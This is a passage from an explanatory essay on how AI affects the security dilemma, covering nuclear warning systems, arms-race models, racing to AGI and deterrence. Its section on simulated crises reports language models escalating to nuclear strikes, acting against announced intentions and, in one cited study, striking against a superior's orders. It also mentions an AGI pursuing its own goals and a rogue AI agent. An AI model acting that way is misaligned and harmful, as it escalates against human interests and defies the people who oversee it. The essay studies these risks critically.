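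*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a growing number of partnerships between AI companies and arms manufacturers. It also describes an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the military services, using AI to organise the incoming information. The plan includes integrating nuclear command and communications. A Chinese planner who reads the plan has reason to think that a better American chatbot today may mean a better American command system in a few years.

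But access to a model does not make it useful in war. CNAS notes that machine learning usually needs a lot of data, and there is little on rare events such as nuclear attacks or on how an enemy will behave in a future battle. Systems trained on too little data often fail when conditions change. Horowitz adds that leadership in a technology is less than half of what makes it military power, because armed forces also need a strategy and methods for using it. Quick conversion to military use is therefore well established for office work, analysis and some planning, but much less so for weapons.

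Even so, states have difficulty reassuring their rivals about military AI. To give up the military potential of its AI, a state would have to restrain a large part of its civilian economy, which would make its citizens poorer in a way that scrapping a bomber does not.

### Faster weapons and delegated decisions

Suppose a state protects its bases by letting its air defences fire without waiting for an operator, because incoming missiles now leave people too little time to react. A rival pilot who strays too close then has no time to explain the mistake over the radio, so the rival sends drones instead and allows them to shoot back without human approval. Each step is a sensible precaution, but together they leave armed systems facing each other with nobody able to intervene in time. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that some analysts fear "flash wars" of this kind.

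Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors fielded machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. According to CNAS, a military that believes its rival is about to deploy an AI system may cut short the tests of its own, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. Both then have less reliable weapons than they would have chosen.

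*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) reports on a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The report concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The game showed that a player who increases autonomy to look determined can also lose some of the ability to stop escalation. One exploratory game with imagined weapons cannot show how often this would happen.

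Uncrewed forces may also worry a rival because they make war cheaper for their owner. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed.

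Speed matters most where nuclear weapons are involved. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours, or to lose its leaders within minutes, has reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. It may also authorize commanders in advance to fire them. Both policies make it more likely that a mistake in a crisis will start a nuclear war.

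The Soviet Union took steps toward automating nuclear retaliation without modern AI. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned.

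Petrov's judgement was valuable because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so the officer should doubt any alarm. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 10,000, and about half of all alarms would be real. The officer would then have much less reason to doubt the system, even though its accuracy had not changed, and a mistake would be much more likely to be fatal.

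AI could make false alarms rarer or more common. Developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, since there is no large set of real ones, and an enemy might find ways to deceive it. Relying on the algorithm could also lead an officer to make mistakes. Horowitz describes experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a display, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it had failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

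Governments know about these dangers, and military leaders generally dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Britain, France and China have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control in 2024. These promises still allow algorithms in the systems a president relies on to know what is happening. A human would still decide, but perhaps within a few minutes and based on a machine's report.

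### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Second-strike capability depends largely on hiding weapons. Russia, China and North Korea move some of their missiles on trucks, and most nuclear powers keep missiles in submarines. If AI helped an enemy find these weapons, it could undo second-strike capability, which Jervis considered the most stabilising feature of the nuclear age.

The enemy might have no such plan. Its navy may only want to protect shipping, and its air force may only want to track North Korean launchers in case of war. Drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their pictures with other intelligence. At sea, seabed sensors in narrow passages could report submarines leaving for the open ocean. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, collected data on the oceans and set out to build AI that could outperform people at tracking. But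 the owner of the submarines and launchers sees a growing ability to destroy them, and may respond with more missiles, higher alert or a faster launch procedure.

Knowing where a launcher is isn't enough to destroy it, because it can move while the missile is in flight. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour. The launcher could then be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of its original position, an area of some 560 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, an attacker would need about 20 warheads to cover the whole area, or fewer if the launcher had to stay on the roads. A drone that guided the missile until it landed would solve the problem, but only if the drone could survive over enemy territory.

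The attacker also needs to find nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it can expect five to survive. The chance of destroying them all is about one in 200. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 60 per cent, and a single surviving launcher could be used to destroy one of the attacker's cities.

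Submarines are harder still to find, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Signals travel poorly under water. Underwater drones are small, with little room for batteries or powerful sensors, and have to stay quiet to avoid being discovered. Horowitz estimates that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that an attacker would first need better batteries and smaller electronics. He concludes that it is unclear whether AI will undermine second-strike forces. Small fleets are more vulnerable, though. Britain normally has only one of its four missile submarines on patrol, so an enemy that destroyed the other three in port would have to find just one at sea.

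These technical doubts may not reassure a government much, because it must guess what AI will be able to find over the decades its submarines are in service. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND warned that better analysis of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and lead them to take more drastic steps.

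One such step might be to automate. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take risks with AI in nuclear systems if they are confident they could retaliate. The United States decided to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has worked on an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate. If he is right, an American sensor network could make North Korea's launch procedures more dangerous even if it never found a missile.

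### The fear of falling behind

Some governments and AI researchers believe that the first state to develop sufficiently capable frontier AI could gain a decisive advantage, for example by breaking into its rivals' networks or designing weapons faster than they can. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A state that believes this may speed up its own programme only to avoid falling behind, but its rival sees this as an attempt to gain the advantage.

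In the stag hunt, the belief lowers the payoff for holding back alone, so a state needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back. The belief may also raise the payoff for going ahead alone above the payoff for mutual restraint, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A state motivated by fear can then behave like a greedy one, even though only its belief about the technology has changed.

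A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead can also come to see attacking that rival as self-defence. In a 2025 proposal discussed by Fujimoto and Benz, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

No one knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still took control of much of Eastern Europe. Those who expect AI to be different argue that it could help build its own successors, so a small lead would grow. CNAS found in 2021 that military spending on AI was modest and looked more like the routine adoption of computers than an intense arms race, though scholars still dispute whether "arms race" is the right term. That finding predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence about governments that now consider civilian models strategically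 important.

### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can experiment on real governments in a nuclear crisis, so some researchers use language models instead. Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model, that interacted for 14 turns. In each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. They did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

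All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during the game. Average military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, although disarmament was available and brought some benefits. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose nuclear attack in 0.21 per cent of its actions and Llama-2-Chat in 0.20 per cent, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions chose it in 7 per cent. In one run, GPT-3.5 justified a nuclear attack on a neighbour by citing the threat from that neighbour's new nuclear weapons.

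The design does not allow a clean test of whether this is a security dilemma, though it looks like one. The researchers based the nations loosely on real ones and gave some of them the aim of changing the world order, so Schweller could say that the others armed because they faced real predators. The models are also old now, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in 12 later ones, including nuclear strikes against a superior's orders.

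In a more elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice knew this.

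| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

*The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.*

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model's own choices were already extreme.

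The deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and lost every game against another model, but its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900 with one. Payne says he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in a real crisis, where deadlines are common.

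Some models described the dilemma they were in. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In another game, Claude described a dangerous spiral but then escalated sharply, arguing that backing down would encourage other rivals.

The rules of Payne's game explain part of this aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The victory conditions did not include casualties. Some models received a warning that their opportunity might not come again, and they produced arguments that they had to act before it passed. The instructions also gave one state's leader a reputation for unpredictability. Any player trying to win such a game, human or AI, has good reason to escalate.

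Payne finds support for Jervis and other strategists in how the models reasoned, but the models' training data almost certainly included those strategists' books or discussions of them. Agreement with the theory is therefore weak evidence that the theory is true of governments. Real leaders consult allies and advisers, can stall for time, and may be terrified. Rivera and colleagues note that people in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious than the models they tested.

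The simulations are more informative about what might happen if governments took advice from such models. They show that two models can recommend very different things in the same crisis, and that an official could change a model's recommendation by mentioning a deadline. This matters because armed forces are now trying out such models for planning and analysis. But Payne's percentages come from 21 games with three models that their makers will soon replace, so they are not estimates of how likely any real war is.

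### How AI could make nuclear rivals safer

AI abilities that frighten a rival might also calm a crisis. An algorithm that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to check whether the attack was real, and one that recognised a false alarm would remove a reason to fire. Neither would endanger the other side's ability to retaliate, so both sides could have better warning at once, just as both can have submarines that nobody can find.

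AI could also help a nuclear power protect its own forces. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stayed out for months would be harder to destroy than ones that had to return to base often, so a country with few nuclear weapons would have less reason to fire them early. But an uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to notice when something goes wrong. Horowitz expects most governments to refuse to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles if they think they would lose control of them.

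Horowitz himself thinks the effect will change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and their expectations match what it can do only once they have more experience with it. Too little trust is also harmful. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, which probably made their army less effective. An officer who ignored a good warning system could likewise miss the evidence that an alarm was false. Horowitz considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

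A RAND study for the US Air Force found that improvements in a single technology are rarely if ever decisive when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate familiar causes of war. AI is likely to arrive alongside faster missiles, cheap drones and more satellites. The risk will depend largely on what states use AI for. A network that only detects launches makes both sides safer, but software that can identify a missile leaving its launcher may not be very different from software that can find the launcher.

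## Arms races and what drives them

States in a security dilemma do not always race. A state may look for allies instead, or decide that it is already safe enough. In a 1979 article, the political scientist Michael Wallace reserved the term "arms race" for cases in which two or more states raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applies this definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

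The pace of growth separates a race from ordinary modernisation. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in a race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. At 4.5 per cent a budget doubles in about 16 years, and at 25 per cent in about three. An air force that replaces old fighters with better ones is modernising, not racing, if its budget grows at the usual pace, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and other scholars use different ones or none.

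Companies that compete to sell AI are not in an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading firms do not build weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. Their customers usually gain from the competition, whereas two countries that both double their armies may be no safer than before.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. His main work on them, *Arms and Insecurity*, appeared in 1960, after his death. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two states. Each equation gives the speed at which one state's arms grow:

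d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction coefficient *k* measures how strongly the first state responds to its rival's arms. The fatigue coefficient *a* measures how much expense restrains further arming, an effect that grows with the state's own arsenal. The grievance term *g* is constant and represents ambition or old resentments, which would make the state arm even if its rival had no weapons. The corresponding terms for the second state are *l*, *b* and *h*.

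The first state stops arming when *ax* = *ky* + *g*, that is, when *x* = (*k*/*a*)*y* + *g*/*a*. If its rival adds one unit of arms, the first state therefore eventually adds *k*/*a* units. The rival responds to each of those with *l*/*b* units of its own, so a full round of reactions turns one unit into *kl*/*ab*. If this number is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles. The race is therefore stable when *ab* > *kl*, meaning that the product of the two states' fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients, so one state's weak response to arms can offset its rival's strong one.

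Suppose the two states are identical, with fatigue of 1 and grievance of 10. Their arms then settle at 10/(1 − *k*), if they settle at all.

| Reaction coefficient | Level at which each state settles | Each state's arms after 10 years, starting from none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 63 |
| 1 | Never settles | 100 |
| 1.1 | Never settles | 172 |

After ten years, an observer would find it hard to tell the race that will stop at 100 from the one that will never stop. Near the threshold of 1, a small change in the coefficient also has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the final level from 100 to 50, as much as halving both states' grievances would. If the coefficient is above 1, settling every grievance will not stop a race that has already begun.

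Richardson tested the idea on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined military spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each year's increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which the total exceeded a fixed level. The fit is striking, but it rests on only four yearly increases. The equations also leave out forward planning, limits on credit and proposals for treaties. Richardson knew this, and said that they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

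Later studies of American and Soviet military budgets often found that a country's own spending in the previous year predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did. Armed services defend their budgets, arms firms lobby, and politicians protect factories in their districts. Spending driven by these domestic pressures may still frighten a rival, but reassurance from abroad would do little to reduce it.

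### Races that trade safety for speed

In Richardson's model, an arms race costs states money. States that skip precautions to finish a new technology first also risk accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this risk. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

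A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win with any level below 0.3, and it prefers nearly a 30 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the follower gains nothing by undercutting it and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two tied teams take no precautions. If the enmity were 0.4, a lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5.

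Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that this race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With an enmity of 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. If they know both capabilities, the average risk is 67 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the same knowledge raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent. Teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small precaution could make them lose.

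In that model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assumed instead that a lead only improves a team's chance of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves that chance more. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Rivals who discover that they are close race harder, but if they discover that one is far ahead, both have less reason to cut corners. Espionage that reveals a large gap may therefore make everyone safer. The overall effect of learning a rival's capability depends on how much a small lead helps and how likely the race is to be close.

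In both models, safety slows a team down. That assumption is less true of weapons that have to work in battle, and CNAS notes that armed forces have strong bureaucratic reasons to want reliable equipment. Even so, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Scharre uses the case as a warning about AI, although the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

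### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace found that disputes between great powers were much more likely to end in war if an arms race had come first. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) and found a much weaker link.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1816–1965 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
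| Diehl, 1816–1970 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the gap between Wallace's and Diehl's findings comes from how they counted. Wallace multiplied the two states' growth rates, so a very fast build-up by one could count as a race even if the other was hardly arming. Diehl required both to have raised their military spending by about 8 per cent a year for three years. Wallace also counted each pair of states separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Diehl merged such disputes, and no arms race preceded ten of his remaining 13 wars.

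Susan Sample tried several measures in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and still found that mutual build-ups made war more likely, though her later work found a much weaker link after 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change. Another flaw in Wallace and Diehl's work was that they started from disputes, so their figures left out arms races that never led to one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead began by identifying arms races between states that were already rivals, and found that the racing pairs had more disputes and more wars.

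None of this shows that the weapons caused the wars. A government that plans a war arms for it, as Hitler's did, and its neighbours arm when they notice. The arms race then appears in the data before the war, but the plan came before both. Long-standing rivals are also more likely both to race and to fight. Researchers can account for rivalry by comparing rivals with other rivals, but they cannot observe what a government secretly expects. An arms race is therefore a decent warning sign of war, but much weaker evidence that stopping the race would have prevented one.

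### Is there an arms race in military AI?

In 2021 Paul Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race. He argued that military spending on AI was too low to qualify, citing an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". He and Michael Horowitz had taken the same view of the spending in a report for the Center for a New American Security that January.

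American spending plans have since grown. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. But most of the money in the 2027 request is not for AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, lists $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for institutions and staff, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

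The Pentagon's budget request would raise the funding of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $226 million to about $54 billion. Part of that increase reflects a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's uncrewed programmes together for the first time.

Congress may not provide all of this money. *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that most of it depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) that without such a bill the department would weigh drones against its most sophisticated weapons. Spending would then shift from one kind of weapon to another without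 growing, which Wallace would call modernisation.

The whole defence request, at $1.5 trillion, is 42 per cent larger than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That growth is far above Wallace's threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's own recommendation as the largest annual discretionary sum in American history after inflation, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average. The committee justifies the money by pointing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the general who presented the drone request pointed to Ukraine. Matching rivals and learning from another country's war are different motives, though a government can have both.

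China's programmes are harder to count. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes state-directed projects, competitions and contracts that turn civilian AI into military equipment. Chinese doctrine has for years anticipated "intelligentised" warfare, built around AI. Peter Quaranto writes for the Kroc Institute that the two countries are "actively racing", and mentions four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, which China showed at an exercise in 2025. Yet China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but too slow for a race. The official figure leaves out some military research, and civilian agencies and companies pay for much of the AI that the army might use.

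Published figures therefore do not show two states driving up each other's AI spending, but American officials now describe a race. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, and the department will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

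Hegseth also launched seven projects. In one of them, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years.

The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its designers or users intend. Hegseth comes close to accepting the trade of safety for speed that Scharre had warned about. The statement is evidence of intent but does not prove that anyone has skipped a test. Some in Congress want more supervision. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate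 committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill both directed the department to develop rules for governing AI and create teams to oversee its models.

### The argument for racing to the strongest AI

The Pentagon's strategy is mostly about adopting models that companies have already built. Some Americans also want their country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme for this on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case from four premises:

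1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
3. Every other state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI or is likely to.

If all four are true, a state should avoid anything that slows its own work and try to slow its rivals. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it early is better. They also argue that a pause would delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study.

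Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the first and third premises but doubt the second. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. A state might dominate rivals 15 steps behind but not those one step behind, and followers can catch up cheaply by copying or stealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leading companies could not currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. A state that feared defeat might even sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres.

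The best reply is that AI may soon do AI research, so a lead of months could grow before anyone copied or stole the results. A thief would also need enough chips to run what it stole. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would make it harder for the leading state to control its own AI, and that a state could not use AI it had lost control of to dominate others.

They also argue that winning the race is itself dangerous. An AGI might pursue goals of its own, a small group might use it to seize power, or a rival might start a war to prevent its completion. Technical work on alignment addresses only the first danger, while laws and treaties take longer than a race allows. If development goes twice as fast, alignment researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if a government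 has already decided not to stop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues supports him, since the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But a rival that sees a country trying to build such a lead may speed up, which could lead to a close race, where precautions are weakest.

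On the fourth premise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no race to AGI was under way when they wrote. Governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. A state that starts racing because it expects others to race may therefore cause the race itself. Advocates of racing can answer that a secret programme would leave little public evidence and that waiting for proof could be fatal.

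Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute using payoffs, which are numbers giving the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing. They revise these payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
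| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row, but it only stops being strictly dominant. Racing there is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their case therefore depends heavily on the final step, in which cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. That requires an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep.

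The numbers are meant only as a ranking, but their sizes determine how much trust a state needs to hold back. With the last row as it stands, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is at least one in three. Someone who thinks domination by a dictatorship would be far worse might replace the 0 with −10, which raises the threshold to about 85 per cent. But if a race would be just as bad, because it would probably end in a catastrophe for everyone, the 1 also becomes −10, and restraint is then at least as good as racing whatever the rival does.

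## Deterrence as an answer

A government that cannot trust its rival can still try to make an attack not worthwhile. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). A state can deter by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker even if the attack succeeds, for example by bombing its cities. It can also deter by denial, which means making the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by fortifying its border.

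### What a threat needs

The encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* states that deterrence works when an attacker's expected loss from punishment exceeds its expected gain from the attack. Suppose an attack is worth 100 points to a state and has a 60 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain is 60. The victim threatens a punishment that would take away 200 points, but the attacker thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the victim would carry it out. The expected loss is 40, so the state attacks. The victim could have prevented this by convincing the attacker that the chance of punishment was 40 per cent, which would have doubled the expected loss to 80. It could also have fortified its border until the attack had only a 30 per cent chance of success, which would have cut the expected gain to 30.

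Deterrence by denial is usually easier to believe than deterrence by punishment. A country under invasion will use its fortifications, but a government may not keep a promise to start a nuclear war on behalf of an ally. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such threats could be believable. A government can take a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that creates some risk of a nuclear war neither side wants. It need not threaten to start one on purpose. If the rival would lose 1,000 points in a war and the city is worth 10, a 2 per cent risk of war is enough to make the rival back down. But over ten such crises, the chance of at least one war is about 18 per cent.

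Schelling also saw that a threat must come with a promise. A gunman who threatens to shoot if his victim takes another step must also convince the victim that he won't shoot if the victim stands still. Likewise, a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

A deterrent threat works only if the state making it can carry it out, the rival believes it and knows which line not to cross, and the state can identify who crossed it. Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting these conditions. Radar and satellites can detect a missile attack and show where it came from, and nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. But nuclear threats are less credible in smaller conflicts. In *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita discusses the stability–instability paradox, the idea that if nuclear war is too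 terrible for either side to start, a limited war may look safe. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and the two countries fought for more than two months.

An attacker who uses biological weapons is much harder to identify, because people fall ill days after a release and the outbreak may look natural. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001. Deterrence by denial is more promising, because vaccines and early detection limit what even an unidentified attacker can achieve. However, biodefence research also arouses suspicion.

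The line is also unclear in cyber operations. Russian intelligence officers spent much of 2020 inside the networks of American government agencies, which they entered through software from SolarWinds. The United States formally blamed Russia and imposed sanctions in April 2021, four months after the discovery. People still disagree about whether the intrusion was espionage or an attack. A state also cannot demonstrate a cyberweapon to make its threats believable, because the rival would then repair the flaw that the weapon exploits.

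A machine does not fear punishment, so a threat against an autonomous system has to deter the government that deployed it. That government may say, perhaps truthfully, that the system malfunctioned. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to respond to a large cyberattack that might have come from an AI agent acting on its own. They wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response. Many also thought that if a rogue agent was to blame, it might already have spread too far for any response to work.

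### Able Archer 83

Deterrence can ease a security dilemma when both sides have second-strike capability, but the forces and alerts that make retaliation possible can look like preparations for an attack.

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach all of Western Europe. America's allies worried that the United States would not risk its own cities to avenge theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to put American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe to show that the United States would take that risk. Soviet planners saw the Pershing II as suited to a first strike because it was accurate and could hit command posts in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

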